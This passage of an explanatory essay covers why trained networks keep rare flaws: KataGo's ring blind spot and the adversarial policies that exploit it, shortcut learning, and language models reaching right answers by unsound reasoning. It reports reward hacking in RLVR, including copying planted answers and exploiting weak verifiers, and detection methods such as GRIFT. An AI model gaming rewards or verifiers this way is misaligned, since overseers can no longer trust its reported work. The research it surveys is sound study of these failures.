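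This shows that the mechanism can work, but Michaud and colleagues had built the assumed structure into the data. Their evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family of models, a few tokens became predictable abruptly at a particular size, but on most tokens the loss improved at several sizes. That could mean most predictions use many quanta, or that learning doesn't come in separate pieces at all. The team also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by which weights they depended on, and checked whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. They measured an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, where their theory predicted 1.08.

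Michaud and colleagues call the idea that everything a network learns is discrete probably their riskiest assumption, and they add that quanta may depend on one another. This matters for reasoning flaws because how rare a skill is depends on how broadly the network has learned it. If checking for zero were an isolated skill, a network would learn it late. If it were a small addition to a general habit of looking for exceptions, which is useful in many other places, the network might learn it with very little extra training.

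### Common positions and important ones

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the same ordering in game-playing programs. AlphaZero is DeepMind's method for learning board games through *self-play*, in which a program plays against itself and its network learns to predict who will win and which moves a search through possible continuations will favour. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes on four games and counted how often each board position came up. The frequencies followed *Zipf's law*, a power law best known from word counts, in which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the first.

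Neumann and Gros measured how well networks that had learned the game Connect Four predicted the winner from each position. The prediction error was lowest for the most frequent positions and rose steadily as positions became rarer. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the most frequent positions come early in the game and are the hardest to analyse. An exact solver took far longer on them than on the rare ones. However, the error didn't show the sharp step between learned and unlearned quanta that Michaud and colleagues' model implies. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because board positions aren't independent skills.

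In two of the games, checkers and Oware (an African seed-capturing game), larger networks played better only up to a certain size, beyond which they played worse. Players gradually clear the board in both games, so different matches often end in the same few nearly empty positions. In Oware, the most common positions are openings, but after about the hundredth place in the frequency ranking, more than 80 percent are late positions. Late positions matter little because even a search with no guidance from the network could find the right move. Larger networks predicted these positions better but predicted the crucial opening positions worse. The largest network at first improved on the openings, then lost much of that ability late in training.

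The quantization model doesn't predict this, because in that model a larger network adds rarer skills without losing the common ones. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the openings were easier to forget because the right prediction for them kept shifting as the program improved, whereas the outcome of a nearly finished game is fixed. However, leaving late positions out of the training data did not fix the problem.

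The experiment shows that average performance across positions can improve while performance on the positions that decide games gets worse. Training weighted each position by how often it appeared, with no extra weight for the positions that decided the result. Developers can choose other weights. Neumann and Gros cite work by Ruoss and colleagues in which a chess network solved more puzzles when trained on positions sampled evenly than when trained on positions sampled in proportion to how often people reach them.

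### The Go program's blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties. Counting liberties is therefore basic to the game, and a beginner can do it by pointing to each one.

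KataGo, a free program created by David Wu, learned Go through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. It chooses each move by combining its network with a search, and *visits* measure how much it searches. A few hundred visits per move are enough to make it stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves, but could not see the network's weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The team blocked that trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained the adversary again.

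The new adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge KataGo to be much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, and it still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

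The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by inducing it to build a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Other programs have the same blind spot. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player that weak should win almost no games against them, and the adversary was choosing its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent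 of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since beaten more Go programs in the same way.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

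### A count that is almost always right

In a 2023 discussion of the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu explained what he thinks is happening. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. Information travels further by passing from neighbour to neighbour over successive layers. A natural way to count liberties is therefore for each stone to pass a running total along its group. For example, if a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one free point of its own, it passes four to the west.

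This works when the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can circle back to where they started, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and treats a doomed group as safe. A correct method would track which points it had already counted, but that takes more of the network's capacity, and Wu thinks it is also harder to learn.

Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo had misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, KataGo stopped making the mistake. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so the simple count works in the rest. He was over 70 percent confident in this general explanation.

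If he is right, the flaw has the same form as dividing by x without checking for zero: a simple rule omits a case that almost never arises. Training puts little pressure on the flaw, since even a player who always lost when a ring appeared would lose fewer than one extra game in a thousand. Self-play probably reduces that pressure further, because KataGo trained against an opponent with the same blind spot, which was therefore unlikely to steer the game towards a ring.

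### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers tried to make rings less rare in its training. From December 2022 they started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported dramatic changes in KataGo's predictions on many of these positions within two months. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, reports that the same network with no search beat the adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games.

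Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, using about half as much computing again as the original attack. The adversary began winning again, taking 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence more thoroughly and tried two others. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They also replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, in which each layer can directly combine information from any two points on the board. This program learned by playing itself and reached about the level of the best human players when it had plenty of time to search.

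None of the three defences held against attackers trained specifically to beat it:

| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
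| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defender searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 percent of games to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. But attackers still needed much less computing than their victims, with the separately trained attacker using less than 5 percent as much and the final attacker of the nine rounds using 26 percent.

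In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture, because Go's *superko* rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu reported in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. The version of the rule makes no difference in well over 99.9 percent of positions, and the shape that the attacker sets up also occurs in ordinary games, where the gift is usually harmless. So this looks like a second case of a network learning a simple rule and missing a very rare exception. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, shallower than the one with the ring, so search corrects it more easily.

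In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and trained it on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's estimated chance of success was 23.9 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same human games. That is a large improvement, but those games came from an attacker trained against KataGo, and the original KataGo defence also did well against that attacker until somebody trained a new attacker.

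### Whether rarity explains the flaw

Tseng and colleagues argue that convolutional networks can't be the cause, because the transformer fails too. Wu's account of totals going round a ring may describe how KataGo in particular fails, but programs with a different structure also fail on rings. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may settle into a style in which neither side explores certain positions.

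Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play alone did not cause the flaw. Their ordinary network learned from human games, and the attack still had a 70 percent chance of working on it. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play. Wu says they are so unusual among professionals that one can become a news item. Rarity therefore explains the original flaw better than either the type of network or the type of training.

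That explanation fits less well with what happened after the repairs. In the nine-round experiment, nearly a fifth of the defender's games were against opponents trying to capture rings, which is hundreds of times the natural rate, yet a new attacker still found a way to beat the defender with a ring. Tseng and colleagues found that with even 16 visits per move, each defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest one. This is evidence against the kind of forgetting predicted by a commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, who thought a program might learn to avoid rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, and keep forgetting the first lesson while learning the second.

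Wu's explanation fits better. There are an enormous number of kinds of ring fight, depending on the ring's size, whether the stones inside can survive, how many liberties each side has, and much else. Self-play covers the varieties of ordinary fight well enough for the network to learn them, but what it learns carries over poorly to rings, and what it learns from one kind of ring carries over poorly to others. Once an attacker has found one kind that wins, it gains nothing by finding another, so nine rounds of training can contain an immense number of ring fights but only a few kinds.

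Rarity still matters on this view, but it depends on how often training presents situations similar enough for the network to treat them alike. A person who understands that liberties are the empty points around a group can treat every ring as the same problem. Tseng and colleagues note that the differences between their attacks are subtle to human players and hardly affect how difficult the attacks are to defend against. The networks treated the attacks as different problems, so making one more frequent in training left the others about as rare as before.

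Developers also have less of an advantage over natural selection here than it first appears. Evolution can't expose people to a rare danger such as thin ice more often so that they learn about it, whereas KataGo's developers could quickly change what their program practised on. But they first needed someone to find the flaw, and the resulting defence covered little beyond the examples they supplied.

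Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computing to be practical, since each win against a repaired network already took more computing than a win against the original. In a nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest either finding attacks with less computing, so that a program can train on many more kinds, or finding methods that generalise from a few. They also mention training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose such weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

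## Shortcuts that work during training and fail elsewhere

KataGo must have met a few rings in training, even if they were too rare for it to learn much from them. Other flaws don't lower the success rate in training (p0 − p1 is zero), because the wrong rule and the right rule give the same answer to every problem the learner meets. Training therefore doesn't correct the error, and more practice on similar problems doesn't help. The learner ends up with whichever rule it picks up more easily.

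### Two rules that fit every example

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this kind under the name *shortcut learning*. To illustrate, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. The intended rule was shape, but a learner could also sort these pictures by position or by counting white pixels. The network learned position, and when the shapes appeared in other places it did no better than guessing.

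Ordinary testing misses this kind of flaw because the data developers hold back for testing is usually a random part of the whole, so it contains the same coincidence. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to guess based on how common pneumonia was there. Animals take shortcuts too. Researchers discovered that some rats, which seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, were smelling the paint.

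### Why simple rules tend to win

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the outcome by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the answers to N training examples in as few bits as possible, when they already have the questions. One way is to send a rule, followed by whatever extra information the rule fails to supply:

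total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × (average extra bits per example)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus an average of 0.1 bits per example to correct its errors, while the right rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no corrections. The shortcut takes fewer bits in total up to 10,000 examples, and the right rule takes fewer after that. But if the shortcut never fails on the training data, it needs no corrections either, so it takes fewer bits however many examples are added.

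Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, where a network had to judge whether each digit was smaller or larger than 5. Colour was an easier clue than shape, but usually a less reliable one. With more data, the networks switched between clues much as ideal compression would. The theory also implies that more data can do harm, because with enough examples it becomes worthwhile to memorise complicated clues specific to the source of the data, such as a set of watermarks. These clues fail elsewhere, just as colour does.

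The preference for simple rules doesn't seem to come only from gradient descent. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes work in which other search methods also favoured simple solutions. In one example, the simple solution took up about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as the complex one, so even a blind search would find it far more often. *Position* (2026), an overview of research on how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks prefer frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple.

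People also tend to learn the simple rule first. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants had to learn a rule with exceptions. When the material came in no particular order, 30 percent were still using the rule alone at the final test. The share was 22 percent when training went from simple to complex, and 57 percent when it went from complex to simple.

Once a network has learned a shortcut, it gets a weaker signal about the right rule. With the loss used in pretraining, the signal towards the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a shortcut raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the signal becomes fifty times weaker, including any signal towards a better way of reaching the same answer. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* describes a related result called *gradient starvation*, in which the stronger one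 feature is, the less the trained network responds to another. In reinforcement learning, the signal disappears once every attempt in a group reaches the right answer by the shortcut.

### A shortcut in stories about belief

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In a typical test, Anna puts some beans in a crate and leaves, Jack moves them to a cupboard, and the question is where Anna thinks the beans are. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, 2026) became suspicious of such tests when a model they had trained did better on the harder questions, about what one person thinks another thinks, than on the easier ones.

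Researchers asked a language model to suggest rules that might answer the questions in eight datasets without keeping track of anyone's beliefs. They turned each rule into a short program and measured how often it was right. Four of the datasets had shortcuts. In ExploreToM, two rules together answer 87 percent of questions. When a question asks for a room, the first rule gives the only room mentioned or the most prominent one. When a question asks for a container, the second rule gives the last one mentioned.

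The team then trained two small Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM in three ways and tested them on another dataset, Hi-ToM. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion weights:

| Training on ExploreToM | Correct on ExploreToM | Correct on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 96.1% | 34.0% |
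| Supervised training on answers | 95.8% | 34.2% |

The written reasoning also got worse. Language models acting as judges rated its logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before reinforcement learning and 1.0 afterwards. Their rating of how faithful it was to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, but Zhong and colleagues consider the increase meaningless, because a model that already has its answer writes very little and doesn't need to make anything up.

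The reward probably favoured the shortcuts here. The untrained model got 62 percent of the questions right, and the two rules get 87 percent. If the model's attempts to track beliefs succeeded about as often as its answers did overall, attempts that followed the rules scored better (p1 exceeded p0), and training made them more common. If the model had already been very good at tracking beliefs, the reward would have favoured tracking them, since the rules get 13 percent of questions wrong.

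Zhong and colleagues also trained the larger model, with the same method, on datasets in which their check had found no shortcuts. On OpenToM, accuracy rose from 46 to 89 percent and logical consistency from 4.2 to 8.3. On ToMATO, which uses conversations instead of stories, accuracy rose from 68 to 90 percent and consistency from 5.4 to 8.8. Training on OpenToM also improved the model's score on ExploreToM, from 62 to 71 percent. When the team changed a word or two in the OpenToM stories to flip the right answer ("like" to "dislike", for example), the model's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for a model that had learned from answers alone.

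The same training method therefore damaged reasoning on one dataset and improved it on others, which suggests that the data made the difference. The shortcuts may not be the cause, though, because the datasets also differ in their stories and types of question. A cleaner experiment would remove the shortcuts from ExploreToM and change nothing else. Hi-ToM is also an odd choice of test, because Zhong and colleagues found that a single rule answers 95 percent of its questions. The lower scores on Hi-ToM show that ExploreToM's shortcuts don't carry over, but a model could have scored high without understanding anyone's beliefs. The drop in logical consistency is better evidence of damage to reasoning, though other language models judged that consistency.

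### Finding shortcuts by their gradients

A check like this works only for shortcuts that a person or a model can describe. Two methods from 2026 instead examine the gradient, which is the change to the weights that training on an example or an attempt would make.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each training example on two signs that it teaches a shortcut. The first is that its gradient points in a different direction from the gradient on a separate set of examples that follow only the true rule. The second is that most of its gradient comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. Their method gives suspicious examples less weight and removes part of their gradient.

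They tested this method on invented problems. In one set, the network has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70 percent of the training examples follow a shortcut based only on whether the first number is at least 5. Across three sets of this kind, accuracy on problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 19 percent with ordinary training to 88 percent with this method.

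That is a big improvement, but the network had only 3.2 million weights, and somebody had to know the true rule already to supply the separate examples. The score was also not especially good at finding shortcuts. Its F1, which combines how many flagged examples are real cases with how many real cases get flagged, was 0.64 out of 1. A simple filter that removes examples on which the model is already very confident reached 0.69. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from how the method treated the examples it flagged. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) builds on much the same idea as the filter. It uses a small model to find examples that are easy to learn early, then shows the main model more of the difficult ones.

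Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They planted the right answer in the prompts for mathematics and programming tasks, and disguised it as an ID number in the mathematics problems. A model can copy the planted answer and still write plausible reasoning. The third set of tasks consisted of multiple-choice logic questions, which a model could answer by guessing.

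GRIFT computes the gradient of each written attempt, compresses it into a short list of numbers and sorts the attempts into two clusters. An inspector (a strong language model in the experiments) then looks at the 16 attempts nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the cheating attempts. GRIFT reached an F1 of about 0.8 on the programming and logic tasks, while a language model that read the attempts for signs of cheating reached about 0.1 and 0.4, respectively.

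GRIFT doesn't need examples that follow only the true rule, which makes it more practical than Cao and colleagues' score. But it works less well once more than 90 percent of attempts use the shortcut, because the clustering tends to split the attempts more evenly than that. The inspector also has to notice something wrong in at least a few attempts. This is easier with planted answers than it might be with a habit like dividing by x, which can look like valid algebra. The same concern applies to other ways of getting reward without solving the problem, such as recalling a memorised answer or exploiting a weak verifier. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that RLVR can directly encourage exploiting weak verifiers.

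### A limit that more data does not change

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, propose a lower bound on the error of a model that relies on a shortcut:

error on new problems ≥ (1 − η) × δ

Here η is the share of new kinds of problem on which the shortcut still agrees with the right rule, and δ is the model's minimum average loss on the rest. If a solver always divides by x, and the case x = 0 again matters in one problem out of fifty, then η is 0.98. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, then δ is 1 and the error is at least 2 percent, however many problems the solver has practised on.

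The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that, on the training data, the right rule provides no further information about the reward once the shortcut's prediction is known. The second is that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the right rule. Neither is guaranteed. For example, ExploreToM's two rules miss 13 percent of questions, which a better method could answer correctly.

The bound also assumes that the model has settled on the shortcut. Given that assumption, it shows little more than that the model fails on problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It is still useful as a reminder that the number of examples doesn't appear in the formula. Adding a billion problems where zero never matters won't help, but adding a few thousand where it does matter could, because they break the first assumption.

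Chen and colleagues also compared outcome rewards with process rewards, on the theory that a model can't produce valid intermediate steps if it takes a shortcut to the answer. They tested models on 472 mathematics problems and on rewritten versions with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. With outcome rewards, a model with 7 billion weights scored 79 percent on the originals and 44 percent on the rewritten versions. With process rewards, it scored 81 and 73 percent. Two other models showed the same pattern, though none of the three had more than 8 billion weights. The "shortcut" in this test is the normal order of operations, which is correct everywhere else, so the experiment may measure the ability to follow unusual instructions more than it measures unsound reasoning.

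### Percentages and counts

The human counterpart of a shortcut that fails on new data is *evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait that helped people's ancestors works badly in modern conditions. In psychology, Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed the related idea of *ecological rationality*, according to which we should judge a mental rule by how well it fits the environment where people use it, not by whether it obeys the laws of logic or probability.

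The standard example is breast cancer screening. Suppose 1 percent of women in some age group have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women who have it and for 9.6 percent of women who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8 percent

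*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the same problem in *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, again about 7.8 percent.

A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that about 4 percent of people solve Bayesian reasoning problems when the numbers are given as probabilities, and about 24 percent when they are given as natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute this difference to evolution, arguing that our ancestors met events one at a time and could count them, whereas percentages are a modern invention (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*).

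On this account, ignoring the *base rate* (how common the disease is) works like a shortcut. With counts, comparing 80 true positives with 950 false ones gives the right answer, because the counts already reflect how few women have cancer. The same comparison with percentages, 80 against 9.6, wrongly suggests an 89 percent chance of cancer. A person who had only dealt in counts would have had no reason to learn to consider the base rate separately.

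The format clearly matters, but that doesn't show that evolution is the reason, since people also count things throughout their lives. The rival *nested-sets* account is that counts help simply because they make it obvious which groups are inside which. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* partly supports this. Tree diagrams raised correct answers from 6 to 22 percent with probabilities and from 42 to 60 percent with natural frequencies, but natural frequencies without a diagram still did better than probabilities with one.

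Three quarters of people fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems even when the numbers are given as natural frequencies (counts of cases). Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of them turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. If evolution did prepare people to reason with counts, a habit they presumably learned at school can override that preparation.

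### Selection on average performance

Mismatch seems to require that people's surroundings changed too recently for selection to catch up. In *Ancestral Origins of Environmental (In)attention*, Barilla and Bhargava (2026) describe how false beliefs can survive even after unlimited time in a stable environment. In their model, beliefs pass down through culture rather than genes. Each generation holds beliefs about how useful it is to attend to the natural environment under different climate conditions, and the next generation learns them mostly from people who did well.

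People in the model must decide how much attention to pay before they know what the weather will bring, so their choices depend only on how much they believe attention is worth on average. Suppose attention is worth 1 in an ordinary year and 11 in an extreme year, and one year in ten is extreme, so the average is 2. Someone who believes it is worth 2 every year makes the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs, and does equally well. If their descendants move to a place where half of all years are extreme, attention is worth 6 on average, but those who inherited the false belief still value it at 2.

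Barilla and Bhargava prove that this happens even when random variation becomes negligible. If beliefs are pulled only weakly back towards some starting point, the belief that prevails is the one closest to that point among those that get the average right. Selection can't favour one of two beliefs that lead to identical behaviour, whereas at the drift barrier it is chance that protects a flaw from selection. However, the model leaves out learning from one's own experience, which could correct the belief within a lifetime.

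The evidence for Barilla and Bhargava's model is indirect. In surveys of about 157,000 people in 78 countries, concern for the environment was highest among people whose ancestors lived in either very regular or very irregular climates. The model can produce that pattern, but only with further assumptions about why attention is useful, and differences between ethnic groups have many possible causes.

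Barilla and Bhargava note that each generation's average belief moves by almost a step of gradient descent, so the mathematics is close to that of training. They add that if people could observe conditions before choosing, selection would correct their beliefs about every condition they faced. A language model reads the problem before it answers, so reward can train it to treat visibly different problems differently, but only for kinds of problems that appear in training.

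### Whether these errors are flaws

Supporters of ecological rationality argue that many supposed biases appear only because a sound mental rule doesn't fit an artificial task. Fenwick and colleagues relay Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's comparison with a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which can fail when given Roman numerals and still be able to do arithmetic.

This is right about the rule, since comparing counts from a single population is a good method, just as dividing by x is when x can't be zero. People go wrong when they use the method without checking that it applies. The 80 percent and the 9.6 percent describe two groups of very different sizes, so comparing them directly is unsound, however well the habit worked in the past. The calculator comparison also overlooks that a calculator with no key for Roman numerals gives no answer, while a person who misreads percentages may tell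 a healthy woman that she almost certainly has cancer.

For AI models, the objection is strongest when nobody has told the model which rule is wanted. Geirhos and colleagues say the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and sorting stars from moons by position was a reasonable reading of the training pictures. The objection is weaker for the models trained on ExploreToM, which were asked what a character believed. Their answers were nearly always right, but their written reasoning was incoherent.

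The objection also affects what to fix. Presenting risks as counts is easy and does help, and it would be the remedy if format were the only problem. But Fenwick and colleagues report that people can learn to solve these problems in either format and retain the skill, so the difficulty with percentages isn't a fixed limit of the human mind.

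## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The models that Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM answered almost every question correctly while their written reasoning deteriorated. An outcome reward doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the final answer. Suppose a problem asks for the largest solution of x² = 2x. In one attempt, the model factors the equation, finds 0 and 2, and answers 2. In another, it divides both sides by x without considering zero, and also answers 2. Both attempts receive the same advantage, so the update makes the unjustified division more likely along with the factoring.

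### Six ways to be right by accident

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, catalogued the ways that flawed reasoning leads to right answers in mathematics. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an outcome reward. Four annotators then went through solutions that had the right answer but unsound reasoning, and sorted the flaws into six kinds:

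| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking for zero, when the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Seeing that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and declaring it even for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing x = 1003 after some confused working, with no justification | 21 |
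| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest possible one happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Most of these flaws would produce wrong answers on other problems. Cancelling the sixes, for instance, also incorrectly turns 26/63 into 2/3, so training on varied problems should weaken that habit somewhat. The wrong sign in the last row may just be a slip. Miracle Steps differ because the written reasoning contains no method that could fail on other problems.

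One of the model's solutions combines several flaws but would still get full marks from a checker that looks only at the final answer. The problem asks for every pair of functions that satisfies a complicated equation for all positive integers n. The model tries two simple pairs and rejects both because they fail at n = 1. It then writes that it will try a different approach and substitutes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the right answer, although nothing earlier in the solution suggests it. It checks this pair only at n = 1, asserts that it works for every n, and rules out other solutions with a calculation that contains an error.

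### Answers that come before the reasoning

To find out where Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer with no working and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83 percent of problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, compared with 63 percent where it had shown one of the other flaws.

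Mang and colleagues think the model memorised many of these answers during pretraining. They argue that the problems are too hard for the model to solve easily without writing out its reasoning, since it got fewer than 20 percent right in a single attempt even with written reasoning. The answers are also hard to guess. On AIME, an American school competition, they are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 percent of the time.

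Memorisation may not fully explain Miracle Steps. For one AIME problem whose answer is 540, the model's candidate answers included 600, 768, 900 and 1,080, which look more like informed estimates than a recalled fact. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between the two.

A model can sometimes reach an answer without using its written reasoning. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward however the model reached it. Recalling a memorized answer should fail on problems the model has never seen, so how strongly training discourages recall depends partly on how many of the training problems are new to the model.

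### How common it is in stronger models

Mang and colleagues then tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems, chosen because their small model sometimes answered them correctly, but only ever by flawed reasoning. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates, from 14 to 48 percent, are probably well above the models' rates on ordinary problems, because the selection favoured problems where tempting but flawed reasoning leads to the right answer.

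A larger study, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026), examined 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It looked for shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or searching through numbers instead of doing the derivation the problem was meant to test. The share of right answers that used a shortcut ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. For GPT-5.5 it was 21 percent. Among all solutions, shortcuts appeared in 2.2 percent on textbook problems, 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on the hardest set.

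A panel of language models judged the solutions. When Ren and colleagues compared the panel with human experts, the panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the solutions the experts had passed. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds.

However, a shortcut in this sense can be sound. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer is correct. Another of their examples does show flawed reasoning. A model asked to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulfate and checked that its proportion of metal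 was right, but never calculated the proportion for the rival compounds.

Newer models mostly take fewer shortcuts. On the same set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5 percent with GPT-5.1 to 37.0 percent with GPT-5.4. It also fell from 50.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4 percent with Opus 4.7, but rose to 35.2 percent with Opus 4.8. Too much else changes between versions for these figures to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

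Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and let them give up if they had no rigorous solution. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent and the models gave up on 22.5 percent of problems. The share of problems that they solved by a proper derivation also fell slightly, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, which suggests that the models had no sound method for many of these problems.

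### The case for trusting the answer

The best argument for rewarding answers alone is the theorem that Wen and colleagues proved about GRPO. Besides assuming that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning at the same problem (p0 > p1), it requires a group of attempts that is large enough to give stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers. If f now stands for the fraction of attempts with flawed reasoning of any kind, then:

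average advantage of a sound attempt = f(p0 − p1) / standard deviation of the scores

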